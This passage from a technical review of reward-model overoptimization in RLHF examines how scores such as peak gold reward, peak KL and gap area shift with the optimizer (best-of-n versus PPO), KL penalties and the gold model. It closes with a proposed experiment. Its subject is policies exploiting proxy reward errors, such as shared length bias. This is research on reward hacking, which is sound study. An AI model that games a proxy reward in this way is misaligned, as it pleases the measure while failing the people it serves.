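Gap areas from different papers have a similar problem, because the papers scale proxy scores differently. In their plots, Aouad and colleagues divide each proxy's scores by their standard deviation, while Gao and colleagues rescale them to fit the gold model's soft labels. For a reward model that ranks responses at random, the first method gives a proxy curve that rises steadily above a flat gold curve, so the area is very large. The second gives the near-zero area described earlier.

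### A different optimizer

Gao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n because each of its steps changes the policy left by the previous step, whereas best-of-n only searches close to the base policy.

Exponential tilting gives the highest possible proxy reward for a given KL divergence. With normally distributed scores, it gains √2·d, or about 1.41d, standard deviations. Best-of-n gains 1.30d to 1.33d, as calculated earlier, which is 92% to 94% of that maximum.

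Trained policies use KL less efficiently than ideal tilting. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) trained policies with DPO using three seeds. The gain, measured with a learned reward model, was about half what ideal tilting would have given at the same KL. Gains at small distances are roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, so DPO would need about four times the KL to match tilting. That factor describes small distances, so it shouldn't be used to convert a peak KL, which lies where gold reward turns down.

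Aouad and colleagues' scaling law also fit almost equally well with best-of-n and tilting. For the 0.6B proxies, √log M gave an R² of 0.992 with best-of-n and 0.991 with tilting. But both methods reweight the same pool of responses from the base policy, so this agreement is little evidence of how well the law would fit under reinforcement learning.

Even the KL values may be calculated differently. Coste and colleagues use the standard formula for best-of-n. For PPO they average half the squared log-ratio between the two policies' probabilities, because the plain average of the log-ratio is noisy and can be negative. The squared version is accurate only when the two policies are close. If the log-ratios of whole responses are normally distributed and the true KL divergence is K, it gives K + K²/2, so 10 nats would appear as 60. Applying it to each token and adding the results would distort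 the total much less, but the paper doesn't make clear which they did. It is safest not to compare peak KL values from their PPO plots with those from papers that use the plain average.

A change of optimizer can also change a method's score. Coste and colleagues tried two cautious ways of combining five reward models, one that takes the lowest of the five scores and one that subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average. They saw no overoptimization with either method under best-of-n, up to 8.4 nats. Under PPO without a KL penalty, both methods reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. Drop height would therefore be zero under best-of-n and positive under PPO. PPO may cause more overoptimization with these reward models, or it may only have pushed the policy further, and we can't tell which from the KL values.

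Plotting gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL makes best-of-n and reinforcement learning look more alike, but reinforcement learning still has the higher gold peak. In Gao and colleagues' setup, a peak gold score from best-of-n therefore understates what reinforcement learning can get from the same reward model.

The proxy reward doesn't determine the gold reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) examined a version of PPO that holds the proxy reward near a chosen threshold. The gold reward kept changing after the proxy reward reached it, so a limit on proxy reward alone may not be enough to detect when overoptimization begins.

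For these reasons, peak KL, α, β and the gap area against KL can be compared only between results from the same optimizer. Peak gold scores have the same unit under both optimizers, so they can be compared, but any difference reflects the optimizer as well as the reward model.

### A KL penalty

The earlier finding that a KL penalty acts like early stopping comes from Gao and colleagues' runs with a 1.2B policy and a 1.2B reward model. If the finding holds generally, the penalty doesn't change the peak gold score, peak KL, α or β, provided the run still reaches the peak. The penalty does change scores taken from the last checkpoint, because it determines where the run ends. It also changes the gap area, since a penalty increased the proxy reward at a given KL.

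Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on training settings, and they used mostly default settings for PPO. They also point out that PPO limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version, which slows the growth of the KL divergence from the base policy too. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they don't know why. The difference would be surprising if every way of limiting KL were equivalent to early stopping.

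Coste and colleagues also varied the penalty, using reward models trained on labels with 25% noise. With a single reward model, only a penalty coefficient of 0.2 eliminated overoptimization, and it significantly reduced final performance. This is compatible with early stopping if the penalty stopped the policy before its performance peaked. With the two cautious combinations of reward models, a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated overoptimization with no notable loss in performance.

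A KL limit chosen for one reward model may be wrong for another. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared an ordinary reward model with one fine-tuned to be pessimistic, so that it is less likely to overrate unfamiliar responses. With the ordinary model, PPO did much better with a KL penalty than without one. With the pessimistic model, a policy still performed well at a large KL divergence from the base policy, so reusing the ordinary model's limit would have stopped training too early.

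### A different gold standard

A synthetic gold model may share errors with the proxies. For example, if both overrate long answers, a policy that writes longer answers gains both proxy and gold reward, and this exploitation looks like improvement on the overoptimization curve.

The effect depends on the type of shared error. Suppose the gold reward is the human reward plus independent normal noise, with 80% of its variance coming from the human reward, and the proxy copies the gold reward exactly. The human gain is then 80% of the gold gain at every n, so the peak gold score is too high but the peak KL is correct. An error that grows as the policy moves further from the base policy is worse because it can also shift the peak KL. If the gold gain is d(1 − 0.2d) and the shared error accounts for 0.1d² of it, the human gain is d(1 − 0.3d).

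| | Gold model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Peak height | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| Peak KL (nats) | 6.25 | 2.8 |
| Gain at 6.25 nats | 1.25 | 0.63 |

A developer who stopped optimizing at the gold model's peak would go more than twice as far in KL as people would prefer and lose a quarter of the best achievable human gain.

The proxy and gold models could plausibly share errors. In their seed experiments, Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from the same pretraining run share many errors. Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models for the policy, the proxies and the gold model, and Raychev and colleagues used Qwen3 for all three. Aouad and colleagues paired Qwen3 proxies with a gold model built on Llama, which should reduce the problem, though models from different companies may still share biases from similar training data.

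The general shape of the curve also appears with human preferences. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which tests training methods with simulated annotators, found that win rates rose and then fell as policies earned more proxy reward, with both human and simulated preferences. The simulated preferences reproduced the decline only when the researchers added random variation to them. The researchers suspect that inconsistent human judgements degrade the reward model and so cause part of the strong overoptimization they saw with human labels.

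Noise-free gold labels, like those of Gao and colleagues, may make reward models look more robust than they would with human labels. Coste and colleagues found, for example, that optimizing the average score of five reward models with best-of-n led to overoptimization with 25% label noise but not with clean labels.

Choi and colleagues used human ratings as the gold standard for summaries, translations and stories. They predicted the gain as A√K + BK, where K is the KL divergence. This is the best-of-n formula with A in place of α and −B in place of β, but they calculated A and B from a sample of rated items before any optimization. A depends on the covariance between proxy and human scores, and B describes the first bend in the curve.

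The forecasts had lower errors on unseen items than forecasts from A alone or from the reliability of the ratings. When Choi and colleagues carried A and B from one dataset to another, the coefficients were useful starting estimates, but recalibrating on the new dataset improved the predictions. This is the most direct evidence on transfer with human ratings, and it suggests that the coefficients don't transfer unchanged. However, the test covers only KL divergences up to 0.1 nats, and even best-of-2 sampling reaches 0.19. A negative B at divergences below 0.1 means the gain is beginning to level off, and they warn against reading it as a forecast of decline.

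Changing the gold standard can also leave a comparison undecided. Raychev and colleagues used a 32B gold judge trained on Reddit votes on stories, which agreed with held-out votes 79% of the time. When they repeated part of their comparison with a different learned judge, the overall result was inconclusive. They fit Elo ratings separately for each judge, so a rating of 800 under one judge isn't equivalent to 800 under another. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, the choice of gold model affected whether gold reward fell at high KL.

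### How each score responds

The table covers doubling the proxy's scores, using a larger policy, replacing best-of-n with reinforcement learning, extending the range of KL, and switching to a new gold model. "Measured" means at least one experiment supports the entry, often only one. "Derived" means the entry follows from a definition or a fitted formula, and "open" means neither an experiment nor a derivation settles it. The proxy column assumes no KL penalty, and the policy column assumes a fixed gold unit.

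| Score | Proxy doubled | Larger policy | RL for best-of-n | Longer KL range | New gold model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak gold score | Same (derived) | Lower (measured) | Higher (measured) | Same once past the peak (derived) | Unit changes (derived) |
| Peak KL | Same (derived) | Almost the same (measured) | Much higher (measured) | Same once past the peak (derived) | Can change (derived) |
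| α and β | Same (derived) | Both lower, similar ratio (derived) | Not comparable (derived) | Stable for best-of-n up to 10 nats (measured) | Can change (derived) |
| Gap area | Changes (derived) | Almost the same (derived) | Not comparable (derived) | Changes (derived) | Open |
| Drop height | Same (derived) | Lower (derived) | Can change (measured) | Grows during a decline (derived) | Can change (measured) |
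| Drop ratio | Same (derived) | Open | More extreme values (measured) | Can change (derived) | Open |
| Degree of overoptimization | Same (derived) | Open | Open | Can change (derived) | Open |

The range measured can reverse a ranking. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4B policy twice with a 4B reasoning judge, first using the judge as released and then after training it on gold labels. The trained judge led to the higher peak gold rating, 803, but by step 460 that policy's rating had fallen to 501, while the policy trained with the released judge was at 542. The trained judge therefore ranks higher when peaks are compared but lower when final policies are.

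### An experiment that would settle it

Testing every reward model with every policy would show how far the scores carry over, but existing studies cover only parts of this design. Kim and colleagues tested 14 public reward models with two policies. Public reward models usually come from a single training run each, so differences between training methods can't be separated from chance variation between runs. Raychev and colleagues had five judge sizes and four policy sizes, or 20 possible combinations for each type of judge, but they say they didn't run them all.

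A workable version could look like this:

1. Choose six ways of training a reward model and train four seeds of each, for 24 reward models.
2. Choose four policies, two sizes from each of two model families.
3. Draw the training comparisons from all four policies. A reward model trained on one policy's responses would have an advantage with that policy.
4. Run best-of-n for all 96 combinations, using one pool of responses per policy.
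5. Run reinforcement learning for the same combinations, with at least two policy seeds if resources allow.
6. Score every response with two gold models from different families, in fixed units.
7. Ask people to compare responses from the gold model's peak with responses from the end of the curve.

Coste and colleagues needed 700 GPU hours for one pool from a 1.4B policy. At that rate, the four best-of-n pools would take about 2,800 GPU hours, and larger policies would take more. Reinforcement learning needs 96 training runs with one policy seed, or 192 with two. For step 7, 400 independent comparisons give a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, which is enough to detect a 57% preference for the peak responses about 80% of the time.

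The experimenter can then divide the variance of each score into parts due to the training method, the policy, the combination of the two, and the seed. A large policy share doesn't affect the ranking of reward models, because it raises or lowers all their scores equally. The combination share matters more, because it measures how much the best training method depends on the policy.

Suppose, for example, that the variance is 0.04 for the training method, 0.09 for the policy, 0.01 for the combination and 0.02 for the seed. If these effects are normally distributed, the chance that two randomly chosen training methods keep the same order in a second experiment is:

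| Seeds averaged per score | Second experiment uses another policy | Second experiment repeats the same policy with new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 75% |
| 4 | 76% | 86% |

With a single seed, rankings from two policies agree 69% of the time, and a repeat with the same policy would agree only 75% of the time. Most of the disagreement between policies is therefore due to seeds. Any report of rank agreement between policies should also give the same-policy figure.

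Peak KL is harder to compare because some curves won't reach their peak. An experimenter can rank an unreached peak above every measured peak at a smaller KL, but needs further assumptions to rank two unreached peaks against each other or include them in a variance calculation. If many of the best reward models have unreached peaks, the experimenter should extend the curves before comparing rankings.
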